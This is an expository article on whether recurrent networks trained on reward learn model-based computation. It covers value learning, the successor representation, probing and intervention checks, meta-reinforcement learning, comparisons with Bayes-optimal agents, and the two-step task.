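# Model-based computation in recurrent neural networks trained on reward tasks, and the conditions that produce it

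## Background: reward training, recurrent networks and what counts as model-based

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network whose internal activity carries over from one time step to the next. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience often train RNNs on reward alone. The network acts and receives a score, and a training rule adjusts its connection weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The researchers don't give it a description of its environment or a procedure for searching through possible futures. Some of these networks still seem to predict the outcomes of their actions and choose based on those predictions, which the literature calls model-based choice. Whether a network does this is hard to test, because it can often make the same choices with a method that needs less computation.

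### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) treats behaviour as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent takes an action a in the current state s, then receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, illustrates this with a small grid in which the agent loses 1 point for every ordinary step, loses 100 for walking off a cliff, and gains 50 at the goal.

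The value of a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy:

V^π(s) = E[r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … | s_t = s]

Values therefore depend on the policy. In Jensen's grid, squares beside the cliff have a low value for an agent that moves at random, because it often falls off, and a high value for one that walks along the edge to the goal.

An agent can learn values without any knowledge of how the environment works. After each step, temporal-difference learning moves the stored value of a state towards the reward just received plus the stored value of the next state:

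V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate. Over many visits, the effect of a reward spreads backwards from the goal to the states that precede it. With a similar rule, the agent learns Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s, and can then pick the action with the highest Q.

Large environments have too many states for a table of values, so a neural network takes the table's place. A feedforward network maps the present observation to an output and keeps nothing. An RNN also has a hidden state h, which it updates at every step from its previous hidden state and the new observation x:

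h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

An output layer turns h_t into action probabilities. Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*, describes the weight matrix of an RNN as its program, and on that analogy the hidden state is the program's working memory. The hidden state lets the network respond differently to two situations that look the same but have different histories. Recurrence also allows more computation before each action, because a designer can apply f several times to one observation, with each round starting from the result of the last. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that runs three such rounds per time step. Extra rounds before an action are called thinking steps.

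### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Suppose an agent stands before two doors. The left door leads to room A, where the reward is 1, and the right door leads to room B, where the reward is 0.5. After enough practice, the agent goes left. The experimenter then removes the reward from room A and places the agent in that room a few times, so that it finds the room empty without having gone through the left door.

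A model-free agent chooses by stored values. Here the values are Q(left) = 1 and Q(right) = 0.5, and what happened inside room A has not changed either, so the agent goes left. Only further trips through the left door can correct Q(left). With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded trip multiplies Q(left) by 0.9, so it falls below 0.5 after the seventh trip.

A model-based agent stores something else: the probability P(s′|a) that an action leads to a given room, and the current reward R(s′) in each room. It works out the value of a door when it needs it:

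Q(a) = Σ P(s′|a) R(s′), summed over the rooms s′

This now comes to 0 for the left door and 0.5 for the right door, so the agent goes right on its first attempt. In longer tasks it has to chain such predictions, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Jensen describes a common compromise, in which the agent searches a few steps ahead and uses stored values for anything further.

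The two agents differ in kind. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated several algorithms on mazes with changes of this sort. Some algorithms failed with every setting, while others passed with suitable settings but could fail with poor ones. The simulations also show that the two-door case is too short to distinguish full planning from one-step prediction. An agent that stores a value for each room and looks one step ahead would solve it, but when Russek and colleagues built such an agent, it failed once the new reward was several steps away.

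Between the two kinds of agent lies the successor representation. An agent of this type stores, for each state s, how often it expects to visit every other state s′ under its usual policy, with later visits discounted:

M^π(s,s′) = E[Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s′) | s_0 = s], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The term 1(s_t = s′) equals 1 when the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the expected visits M by the current rewards r gives the values, V = Mr. When room A loses its reward, the values change at once and the agent goes right without any simulation.

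It can fail when the routes change. In a version of the task with a hallway behind each door and the original rewards restored, the experimenter swaps where the hallways lead, so that the left one now opens into room B and the right one into room A. The agent learns this by being placed in the hallways, never at the doors. If it keeps one row of expected visits for each door, those rows still link the left door with room A, so it goes left. A model-based agent combines the old step (left door to left hallway) with the new one (left hallway to room B) and goes right.

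| What the agent stores | Room A's reward drops to 0 | The hallways swap rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each door | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| Expected visits after each door, and current rewards | Right (correct) | Left (wrong) |
| One-step transitions, and current rewards | Right (correct) | Right (correct) |

Psychologists run the same pair of tests on people. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then started from the middle stimuli and found that either the rewards or the final stimuli had been swapped. Finally, they chose between the two opening stimuli, which they had not seen since the swap. Jensen cites a study in which people coped better with changed rewards than with changed transitions, as the successor representation would predict. But the successor representation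 can also fail when rewards change, because its expected visits depend on the old policy. A large new reward in a corner that the agent hardly ever visited adds little to any value, so the agent may never turn towards it.

### The training rule and the trained network

The term "model-free" can describe the rule that trains a network or the computation that the trained network performs. Many of the networks at issue learn by policy gradients. In the version that Jensen derives, the weights θ move in the direction

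Σ (R_t − V(s_t)) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t), summed over time steps t

where R_t is the discounted reward that followed time t. Actions that turned out better than expected become more probable and the rest less so. The environment's transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the derivation, and for this reason the rule counts as model-free.

A network trained with a model-free rule need not be model-free itself. The rule updates the network based on reward, regardless of how the network arrived at the action. If computing the consequences of actions in its hidden state earns the network more reward than habit does, the same updates will strengthen that computation. Jensen describes a case in which slow, model-free training produced a fast learning algorithm that runs in an RNN's activity while its weights stay fixed, a result known as meta-reinforcement learning.

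An agent can have a built-in world model and still not plan. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an RNN to predict the next frame of a car-racing game in compressed form, then gave its hidden state to a separate controller, a linear map with 867 parameters. The controller averaged 632 points from the compressed frame alone and 906 with the hidden state added, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. It reacted to information about what was coming that the hidden state already held, and never simulated hypothetical futures.

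Bush and colleagues sort the best-known agents by how much of a model and search procedure their designers supplied. AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go, has both a given model of the game and a handwritten search. MuZero learns its model but keeps a handwritten search. I2A learns its model and part of its search. Thinker learns all of its search but still searches through an explicit model. Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the recurrent architecture that Bush and colleagues examined, has no explicit model or search. That the first four systems use a model is clear from their design. A DRC agent has only generic recurrent layers, so any planning would have to emerge in training, and finding it takes experiments on the trained network.

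### Four checks

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Their definition leaves open how the agent makes its predictions, and it sets no separate requirement for what happens when the task changes. A stricter standard for model-based computation consists of four checks:

1. The network carries information about transitions, that is, about which states follow which, given the action.
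2. It combines this information with current goals or rewards to evaluate possible futures before it acts.
3. The result of the evaluation causes the action.
4. Its choices adjust correctly when rewards or transitions change in ways that it could not have memorised.

Transition information is usually the easiest part to find. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a given quantity from the network's activity, and measure how often it is right. A high score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network learned. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by training identical probes on the raw observation and comparing the scores. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews another safeguard, control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes accurate probes that had only exploited the format of the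 task. Even when a probe's score does reflect the network, it shows only that the information is present. That information may be "leftover" from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, and unused in later computation.

A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the probe may be too simple, or the transition structure may be stored in the weights, where a probe of the activity can miss it. Analysts can search the weights directly for a pattern of connections from each state to its successors. However, Russek and colleagues note that a single layer of weights can hold the entire successor representation matrix M, which an analyst could mistake for a one-step model. If T is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's policy, then M = (I − γT)^{−1}, where I is the identity matrix. Both matrices link neighbouring states, but M also links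 states many steps apart, so an analyst has to check those distant pairs before calling the pattern a one-step model.

It is harder to establish whether the network evaluates futures. Improved performance from thinking steps is a hint, but Bush and colleagues caution that mechanisms other than planning could produce planning-like behaviour. Probes applied after every round of computation can reveal more, such as a candidate path that is judged poor and replaced by a better one before the agent moves. Decoding a future from the network is not enough by itself, because Ha and Schmidhuber's controller received information about the future as input and only reacted to it reflexively, and a fixed habit also makes an agent's later moves predictable. The evidence is much stronger if changing only the rewards also changes the internal ranking of futures, or if analysis of the weights locates where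 predicted states and rewards are combined. The successor representation would pass both tests with a single multiplication and no rollout, which is one reason to test the network with changed transitions between states as well.

Testing a causal claim requires an intervention. The experimenter overwrites part of the hidden state, often with activity from another run, and observes whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. Probe scores are a poor substitute for this test. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In middle layers, replacing the activity flipped the answer even though probes recovered little of the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count, but replacing the activity no longer affected the answer.

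Interventions can mislead by putting the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural states for some category fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, with (r, 0) and (0, r) on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of the first state into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Such a shift can be harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that is inactive in normal operation and happens to produce the behaviour the experimenter expected. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that an intervention along a learned direction can do this even when the edit is no larger than natural variation, so checking the size of the edit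 will not reveal the problem. Replacing the whole state at the same place is a useful comparison because it does not activate the dormant pathway. Bush and colleagues used a different control, in which they intervened along random directions with similar strength.

The last and oldest check is behavioural. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the classic version, outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter pairs one flavour with illness in a different place, then lets the animal choose between the levers while neither delivers anything. Because the animal has no outcomes to learn from during this test, a preference for the lever that produced the other flavour must come from knowledge of what each lever produces.

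Tests that repeat the same changes many times are weaker evidence that an agent is model-based. Akam and colleagues simulated two kinds of agent on the two-step task, a standard laboratory test. One used a fixed rule to choose its next action from the last trial's events, and the other only tracked which of two hidden conditions currently held. Both looked model-based. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that counters this by occasionally reversing the transition probabilities, which breaks the long-run link between where reward appeared and which action is right. This may not be enough for an artificial network, because training can run to millions of steps, and if the reversals occur in training, the network can learn a response to each arrangement. It is safer to test the network with a change that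 never occurred in training.

Failing such a test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a network may evaluate futures correctly using a wrong model. Ha and Schmidhuber found that a wrong model can badly mislead a controller when they trained one entirely inside their RNN's simulation of a shooting game. When the simulation's randomness was set low, the controller survived for 2,086 time steps in it, partly by moving so that the simulated monsters never fired. In the real game it survived for 193, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random.

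## How reward training can produce a second learning algorithm inside the network

In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), training an RNN on many related tasks produces fast learning in the network's activity. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) both described the method in November 2016. Wang and colleagues recount a precursor in supervised learning from 2001, when Hochreiter and co-workers trained an RNN on a series of related problems and, at each step, gave it the correct answer to the previous step. After enough problems, the RNN could learn new ones without any change to its weights. The 2016 papers replaced the correct answer with the network's last action and the reward that followed.

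### Two loops in one network

The simplest case is a two-armed bandit. The agent repeatedly picks one of two options, or arms, which pay 1 with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and otherwise pay nothing. In Wang and colleagues' version, a training episode runs as follows:

1. The experimenter draws new values of p₁ and p₂, each uniformly between 0 and 1, and resets the network's hidden state.
2. At every step the network receives its last action, the last reward and the step number. In tasks with several states it also receives an observation of the current state.
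3. A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer updates the hidden state. An LSTM is an RNN with learned gates that control what enters its memory, what stays there and what reaches the output.
4. The network produces two outputs from the hidden state: a probability for each action (the "actor") and an estimate of the reward still to come (the "critic").
5. The training rule adjusts the weights by policy gradients, with the critic's estimate as V, and also moves that estimate towards the rewards that actually came.

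The last step changes the weights slowly over thousands of episodes, and this process is the outer loop. Because the arms change with every episode, the weights cannot store which arm is better, but they can store a way to find out from the actions and rewards so far. The resulting fast adaptation in the hidden state is the inner loop.

Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM of 48 units for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each. They then set the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes. Because the weights were fixed, any improvement within a test episode had to come from the network's activity.

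Duan and colleagues let each task last for several episodes. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when the task changes, and an extra input signals the end of an episode. Training maximises the total reward over all the episodes of a task, so a long search in the first episode can be worthwhile if the network remembers what it found. In their maze experiment, an agent with camera-like input looked for a target that stayed in place for two episodes. Successful searches took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, although the agent occasionally forgot the target and searched again.

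The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the separation into inner and outer loops is theoretical here, because a single RNN represents the whole policy.

### A bandit, trial by trial

Suppose the left arm pays with probability 0.3 and the right arm with probability 0.7. To learn this, a hidden state needs to carry only four numbers: the rewarded and unrewarded pulls of each arm. If every payout probability was equally likely at the start, the expected payout of an arm is (rewarded pulls + 1)/(all pulls + 2). Four trials might go like this:

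| Trial | Arm | Reward | Left: rewarded, unrewarded | Right: rewarded, unrewarded | Expected payout, left | Expected payout, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Left | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

The agent began with no preference and now favours the right arm, although its weights have not changed since before the first trial. The weights implement one fixed rule for updating the counts and another for turning the counts into a choice. An LSTM has no labelled counters, but its activity can carry the same information in another form.

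The best updating rule depends on the training tasks. If the two arms' reward probabilities always add up to 1, an unrewarded pull of the left arm is also evidence in favour of the right arm. After that first pull, the expected payouts are 1/3 for the left arm and 2/3 for the right, even though the agent has not yet tried the right arm. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on such linked arms did better than networks trained on independent arms when tested on linked arms, but worse when tested on independent ones.

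The inner loop can also learn at a very different speed from the outer one. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and co-authors, 2018) proposes that the brain has the same two loops. In this theory, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then does the fast learning. In one simulation, the payout probabilities were stable for a while and then volatile. The network's choices implied a learning rate that rose in the volatile periods, as it does in people, and that was orders of magnitude above the 0.00005 used to train the weights. The two rates are in different units, since one scales changes to weights and the other scales changes to estimated payouts, but a step size of 0.00005 could hardly have produced a clear shift in preference within a few trials.

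### How well the inner loop learns

Wang and colleagues scored their networks by regret, the expected reward that an agent loses by pulling the worse arm:

R_T = Σ (μ* − μ_{a_t}), summed over trials t = 1 to T

Here μ* is the expected payout of the best arm and μ_{a_t} is that of the arm the agent chose. On independent arms, the networks had less regret than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound). Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each arm from the current evidence and picks the arm with the highest draw, while UCB adds a bonus to arms with few pulls. The networks had more regret than the Gittins index method, which scores each arm by its expected payout and by how much the agent might still learn from it. For independent arms with discounted rewards, the Gittins method is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other strategy earns more on average over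 the task distribution. The curves show the five best of 100 randomly drawn training settings, chosen on one half of the test episodes and plotted on the other. They are evidence of what the training method can achieve, but a typical run may do worse.

Duan and colleagues tested the method with more arms. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, their network earned 6.7 on average, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins method and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell short, earning 438.9 compared with 463.7 for the Gittins method. To find the cause, they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it matched the Gittins score. The architecture could therefore implement a better algorithm than the one it learned from reward.

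The inner loop can also handle content that never appeared in training. Wang and colleagues adapted a classic experiment with monkeys, in which one of two unfamiliar objects hides food over a series of trials. Their network chose between two photographs instead. The test photographs came from a set of 1,000 that it had never seen. A successful network chose the rewarded photograph on every trial from the second onwards, even when its first guess had been wrong. However, even with the better of two architectures, only 43% of random starting points led to top performance.

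### Why training favours Bayes-optimal adaptation

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why networks trained with the reward rule should come close to weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, even though the reward rule contains no instruction to do so. The argument starts with prediction, where it is easiest to follow.

An experimenter tosses each of a large number of coins twice, and the coins' probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the first tosses come up heads. Of the coins that came up heads first, two-thirds do so again, because this group has more coins that favour heads. A network trained to predict the second toss receives only the result of the first, with no information about which coin produced it. If training penalises predictions by their log loss, the network's best prediction after heads is a 2/3 probability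 of heads, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. The network never has to apply the rule, because the experimenter's sampling already produces the right frequencies and the network only has to fit them.

In general, let θ stand for the hidden task and x_{<t} for everything the network has received before time t. Averaged over training, the next observation follows

P(x_t | x_{<t}) = Σ P(θ | x_{<t}) P(x_t | θ, x_{<t}), summed over tasks θ

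The first factor is the Bayesian probability of each task given the history. To minimise its average loss, a network must reproduce this mixture, so its memory must keep whatever part of the history affects the prediction, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic. For the coins, this is the number of heads and the number of tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM of 20 cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The plot closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts, in which heads then tails leads to the same point as tails then heads.

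Choosing actions is harder, because an action also determines what the agent will find out. If b stands for the current counts and b′ for the counts after arm a has paid r, the value of pulling arm a is

Q(a | b) = Σ P(r | a, b) [r + γ max Q(a′ | b′)], summed over rewards r

where the maximum is over the next action a′. A Bayes-optimal agent picks the arm with the highest Q, so it will sometimes pull an arm with a lower expected payout in order to learn about it. During training nobody supplies this best action. The policy has to improve while the network is still learning to interpret its evidence, and Ortega and colleagues regard this as far more challenging than prediction. The shortfall with 50 arms is an example of the difficulty.

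The argument holds for a network that reaches the minimum of its training objective and has enough memory and a suitable architecture to represent the solution. It does not cover situations outside training, including episodes longer than the training episodes. It also does not determine the solution's internal form, so two training runs can produce different memory states that support the same predictions.

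Ortega and colleagues add that an inner loop could arise even when nobody has designed a set of tasks. If a network and its environment each have finitely many states, at least one network state must keep recurring in an endless stream of data. Each stretch between two recurrences of that state then works like an episode that starts with memory reset, and the environment's state at the start of the stretch serves as the hidden task. The designers would have little control over what such a network learned to learn.

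### Comparing trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting coin tosses or draws from a bell curve, and four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten LSTM networks per task, for 10 million steps on prediction tasks and 100 million on bandits, and evaluated them on 500 episodes.

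Mikulik and colleagues compared the behaviour of the trained networks with that of optimal agents, using predicted probabilities in the prediction tasks and average reward in the bandits. By these measures, the networks were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agents. The runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. The bandit measure is less strict because it ignores differences in choices that don't reduce reward. They chose it because a bandit can have several optimal policies.

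They then compared the internal states, with a method from computer science called simulation. One machine simulates another if there is a consistent way to translate each state of the second into a state of the first, so that the outputs still agree. The procedure had four steps:

1. Feed the same history to the trained network and to the Bayes-optimal agent, and record their states. In the bandits, the trained network's own choices generated the history.
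2. Reduce the network's 64 or 512 state dimensions to as many as the optimal agent needs, between two and four.
3. Train a separate small network to translate the states of one agent into those of the other.
4. On new episodes, measure the error of the translated states, and the change in output when the second agent continues from them.

Translation from the trained network to the optimal agent worked very well for both states and outputs. In the opposite direction, the states matched fairly well, but the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep more detail than they need. The optimal agent treats heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads as the same state, but the network may store them differently, and no translation can turn one state into two. The procedure may also contribute, because it places a translated state in the network by setting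 all the remaining dimensions to their average values, and that combination may never occur in normal operation.

Some of the agreement doesn't come from learning, since even untrained networks had states that translated well into those of the optimal agent in the bandit tasks. A large random RNN tends to send every history to a different state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from that state. The few dimensions kept in the second step captured 93% to 98% of the variance before training and 88% to 97% after. Comparing outputs is therefore more informative than comparing states.

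The results support the view that, on small tasks, reward training can produce a network that keeps the right summary of its experience and acts on it almost optimally. They are weaker evidence about how the network chooses an action. The recursive formula for Q resembles planning in that it evaluates an action by the decisions that could follow, but the optimal bandit agent in this study did not compute it during an episode. Mikulik and colleagues had computed the Gittins indices beforehand, so the agent only updated its counts and looked up the answer. A network that matches this agent may do the same, using answers worked out in the outer loop. An agent's actions in a bandit also do not lead to new states of the environment, so the tasks had no transition structure to learn.

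### Which algorithm the network has learned

An inner loop can learn from reward without being model-based. The earlier example, in which left and right doors lead to rooms A and B, shows how little reward reveals. Suppose that in each episode one room now gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent has to find out which is which.

A model-free network could keep a single number N, its preference for the left door. It adds 1 to N when the left door brings a reward or the right door brings none, subtracts 1 otherwise, and goes left whenever N is positive. Another network could use latent-state inference, tracking the probability of a hidden condition of the task, in this case that left is currently the good door. That probability is 9^N/(9^N + 1), and the network goes left when it exceeds one half. A model-based network could estimate the reward in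 each room, predict which room lies behind each door and go to the better one. All three go left exactly when N is positive, so they receive the same rewards, and a training rule that uses only reward cannot favor one over the others on that basis. Which one training produces would have to depend on the architecture, the starting weights and how easily small weight changes lead to each solution.

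The experiments show signs of the first two kinds. Wang and colleagues tested networks on bandits whose probabilities drifted slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. They fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule, V ← V + α(r − V), which is model-free, to the networks' choices. The fit improved when the learning rate α could vary with the speed of the drift, and improved further when they allowed for unexplained choices, so they concluded that the network was not using exactly this rule. A network that inferred the speed of the drift could produce the same pattern.

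A task that Wang and colleagues simulated in 2018 provides evidence for latent-state inference. Only one of two targets gave a reward, and from time to time the rewarded target switched. After a single surprising outcome on one target, the network's value estimate for the other target changed too. Its activity at the start of each trial formed two clusters, one for each hidden condition, and jumped from one to the other after a reversal. A network can switch between two familiar conditions in this way without predicting where an action leads.

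Behavior that looks like foresight can come from a fixed routine. In another of the 2016 experiments by Wang and colleagues, nine arms paid 1, one arm paid 5, and an eleventh paid at most 1 but revealed by its payout which arm was worth 5. Each episode had five pulls. Trying the ordinary arms in turn until one paid 5 would earn 11 on average, while starting with the eleventh arm would earn 20.55. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then the best one. This is the right strategy, and it gives up reward on the first pull to gain information. But the informative arm was the same in every episode, so the network could have learned a fixed routine of pulling arm 11 and then the arm it indicates.

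A transition model is more useful in tasks where actions lead to new states. Duan and colleagues generated random environments with ten states and five actions, and drew new transition probabilities for each task. After 10 episodes in a new environment, their network had earned a reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of several algorithms that explicitly estimate the environment and compute a policy from the estimate. After 100 episodes, the network had earned 1,913.7 and the best of those algorithms 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues attribute the network's early lead to more aggressive use of whatever had already earned reward, when there was too little data to estimate the transitions well. A model-free inner loop could have the same advantage, so the scores don't show whether the network's learning was model-based or model-free. On the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to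 distinguish the two kinds of learning, Wang and colleagues' network made choices like those expected from a model-based agent, though they warned that other interpretations were possible.

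## The two-step task, and cheaper strategies that look model-based

The two-step task is designed to make model-free and model-based learners choose differently after the same events. Nathaniel Daw and co-workers introduced it in 2011 to study human decisions, and researchers have since used it to find out what kind of learning algorithm a trained RNN implements in its activity.

### The task and its signature

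The agent starts each trial by choosing between two actions. Action 1 usually leads to state 1 and action 2 usually leads to state 2, but a rare transition takes the agent to the other state. The two states give rewards with different probabilities, which change over time, so the agent has to keep working out which state is better.

Suppose the agent takes action 1, lands in state 2 by a rare transition, and receives a reward there. A model-free learner raises the value of action 1, so it tends to repeat that action. A model-based learner raises the value of state 2 instead, so it tends to switch to action 2, which usually leads there.

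| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

Researchers measure this with the stay probability, the share of trials on which the agent repeats its previous first choice. For a model-free learner, it depends only on whether the last trial was rewarded. For a model-based learner, it depends on the combination of reward and transition. This interaction is the standard signature of model-based choice.

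In Daw's original version, 70% of transitions are common. Each state they lead to offers a second choice between two options, whose reward probabilities drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. Because so much depends on chance, planning earns almost no extra reward. When Akam and colleagues simulated this version with the best settings for each agent, a model-free agent earned a reward on 55.8% of trials and a model-based agent on 55.7%, while random choice earned one on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) likewise found that planning brought no gain on the original task.

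Akam and colleagues therefore also simulated a reduced version with common transitions on 80% of trials and no second choice. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The model-based agent earned a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the model-free agent. The experiments on trained networks use similar versions, in which one state usually gives a reward and the other usually does not.

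### Networks that show the signature

In the 2016 version by Wang and colleagues, 75% of transitions were common. In each ten-trial episode, one randomly chosen state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode. After the network was trained with a model-free rule, its stay probabilities had the full model-based pattern. Without the last reward as an input, the network performed at chance.

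A model-free system with a suitable representation of the task's state could make the same choices as a model-based one, and Wang and colleagues suspected that their own network worked this way. They thought a more explicitly model-based mechanism might need more varied training, and cited earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes had approximated dynamic programming, a method that computes values from a known model.

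Their 2018 study used common transitions with a probability of 80%, again the same in every episode, and the good state had a 2.5% chance of changing on each trial. Eight networks, trained from different random seeds for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, showed the model-based pattern. In the network that Wang and colleagues analysed, the reward prediction errors (the differences between what the critic had predicted and what then happened) closely matched those of a planning algorithm on the same trials (r² = 0.89). They had almost no correlation with the part of a model-free learner's errors that the planner did not share (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷).

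This is good evidence against an ordinary model-free learner. It is weaker evidence for planning, because the reference planner combined transitions with rewards and also used the task's true structure to track the probability that state 1 was currently the good one. A network that tracked only which state was good, which is hidden from it, could learn similar reward predictions for each state, and its critic could learn from experience how much reward to expect before a transition.

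Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gave a network a long-term memory as well. At the end of each trial, the agent stored the contents of its LSTM memory together with a pattern that identified the trial's outcome. When a similar pattern appeared later, the agent retrieved the stored contents and mixed them into its current memory:

c_t = i ∘ c_in + f ∘ c_prev + r ∘ c_ltm

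c_in comes from the current input, c_prev is the previous memory, and c_ltm is the retrieved memory. The gates i, f and r contain learned values between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The first two terms are an ordinary LSTM update, and the third adds the retrieved memory.

The first 50 trials of an episode had no reminders. Each of the last 50 began with a reminder, which was a pattern from an earlier trial. If the agent reached the same state as on that earlier trial, it received the same reward. A reminder of a reward in state 2 therefore made action 2 the better choice, whichever action had led there the first time. The proportion of common transitions was 90%, and this also stayed the same across episodes.

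Ritter and colleagues tested the interaction between reward and transition with an analysis of variance, whose F statistic compares the variation due to an effect with the unexplained variation:

| Choices analysed | Earlier trial used as the predictor | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without reminders | Immediately preceding trial | F(1, 1853) = 9,134 |
| Trials with reminders | Immediately preceding trial | F(1, 1893) = 295 |
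| Trials with reminders | Trial shown in the reminder | F(1, 1850) = 5,975 |

All three effects were highly significant, but the middle one was much smaller. Ritter and colleagues interpret it as a partial carry-over of the strategy from trials without reminders, since it brought no benefit when a reminder was available. The gate r was more open on trials with reminders than on those without, and more open on correct choices than on errors, which suggests that the agent was using the retrieved memories.

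A large F statistic shows that the signature is strong, but not what produced it. The agent could recall that state 2 had been rewarded and then follow a learned rule to choose action 2. Because action 2 led to state 2 90% of the time throughout training, the rule would never need to change.

### Rules that replace planning

Akam and colleagues described this problem in 2015, before any of these network experiments. Their simulations also revealed a simpler problem, in which a model-free learner with no such rule shows an interaction.

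The cause is the preference an agent had before the trial. An agent with a strong preference is more likely to choose correctly, and a correct choice makes some outcomes more likely. In the reduced task, a correct choice leads to a rewarded common transition with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and to an unrewarded rare one with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. These two outcomes therefore follow 80% of correct choices but only 20% of incorrect ones. Agents tend to repeat their choice after them simply because they already favoured it.

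Adding a term for whether the last choice was correct removed the false interaction from the model-free agent's results. It also reduced the model-based agent's interaction by 32.3%, so part of that interaction had the same cause. This artefact is unlikely to explain the networks' results, because a model-free agent that shows it still tends to repeat any rewarded action, whereas the networks tended to switch after rewarded rare transitions.

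The fixed rules are harder to rule out. An agent can learn four responses, one for each combination of state and outcome on the last trial:

- reward in state 1: choose action 1
- no reward in state 1: choose action 2
- reward in state 2: choose action 2
- no reward in state 2: choose action 1

Akam and colleagues call this strategy "reward-as-cue". Ordinary model-free learning can produce it if the agent treats the last trial's result as part of its current state. The agent then chooses by a fixed habit that works whichever state is good, without predicting anything. With the best settings for each agent, one using this strategy earned more than the usual model-free agents. But the strategy uses only the last trial, whereas a model-based learner is also influenced by earlier trials, to a gradually decreasing extent. An analysis of several past trials can therefore distinguish the two. Wang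 and colleagues ran such an analysis in 2018.

Latent-state inference also passes that analysis. The agent assumes that either state 1 or state 2 is good, updates the probability of each after every outcome, and allows for a switch before the next trial. It then usually chooses action 1 if state 1 is more likely to be good and action 2 otherwise. Past rewards influence later choices through this probability, so their effects fade gradually, as in a model-based learner. The latent-state and model-based agents' earnings did not differ significantly on the reduced task.

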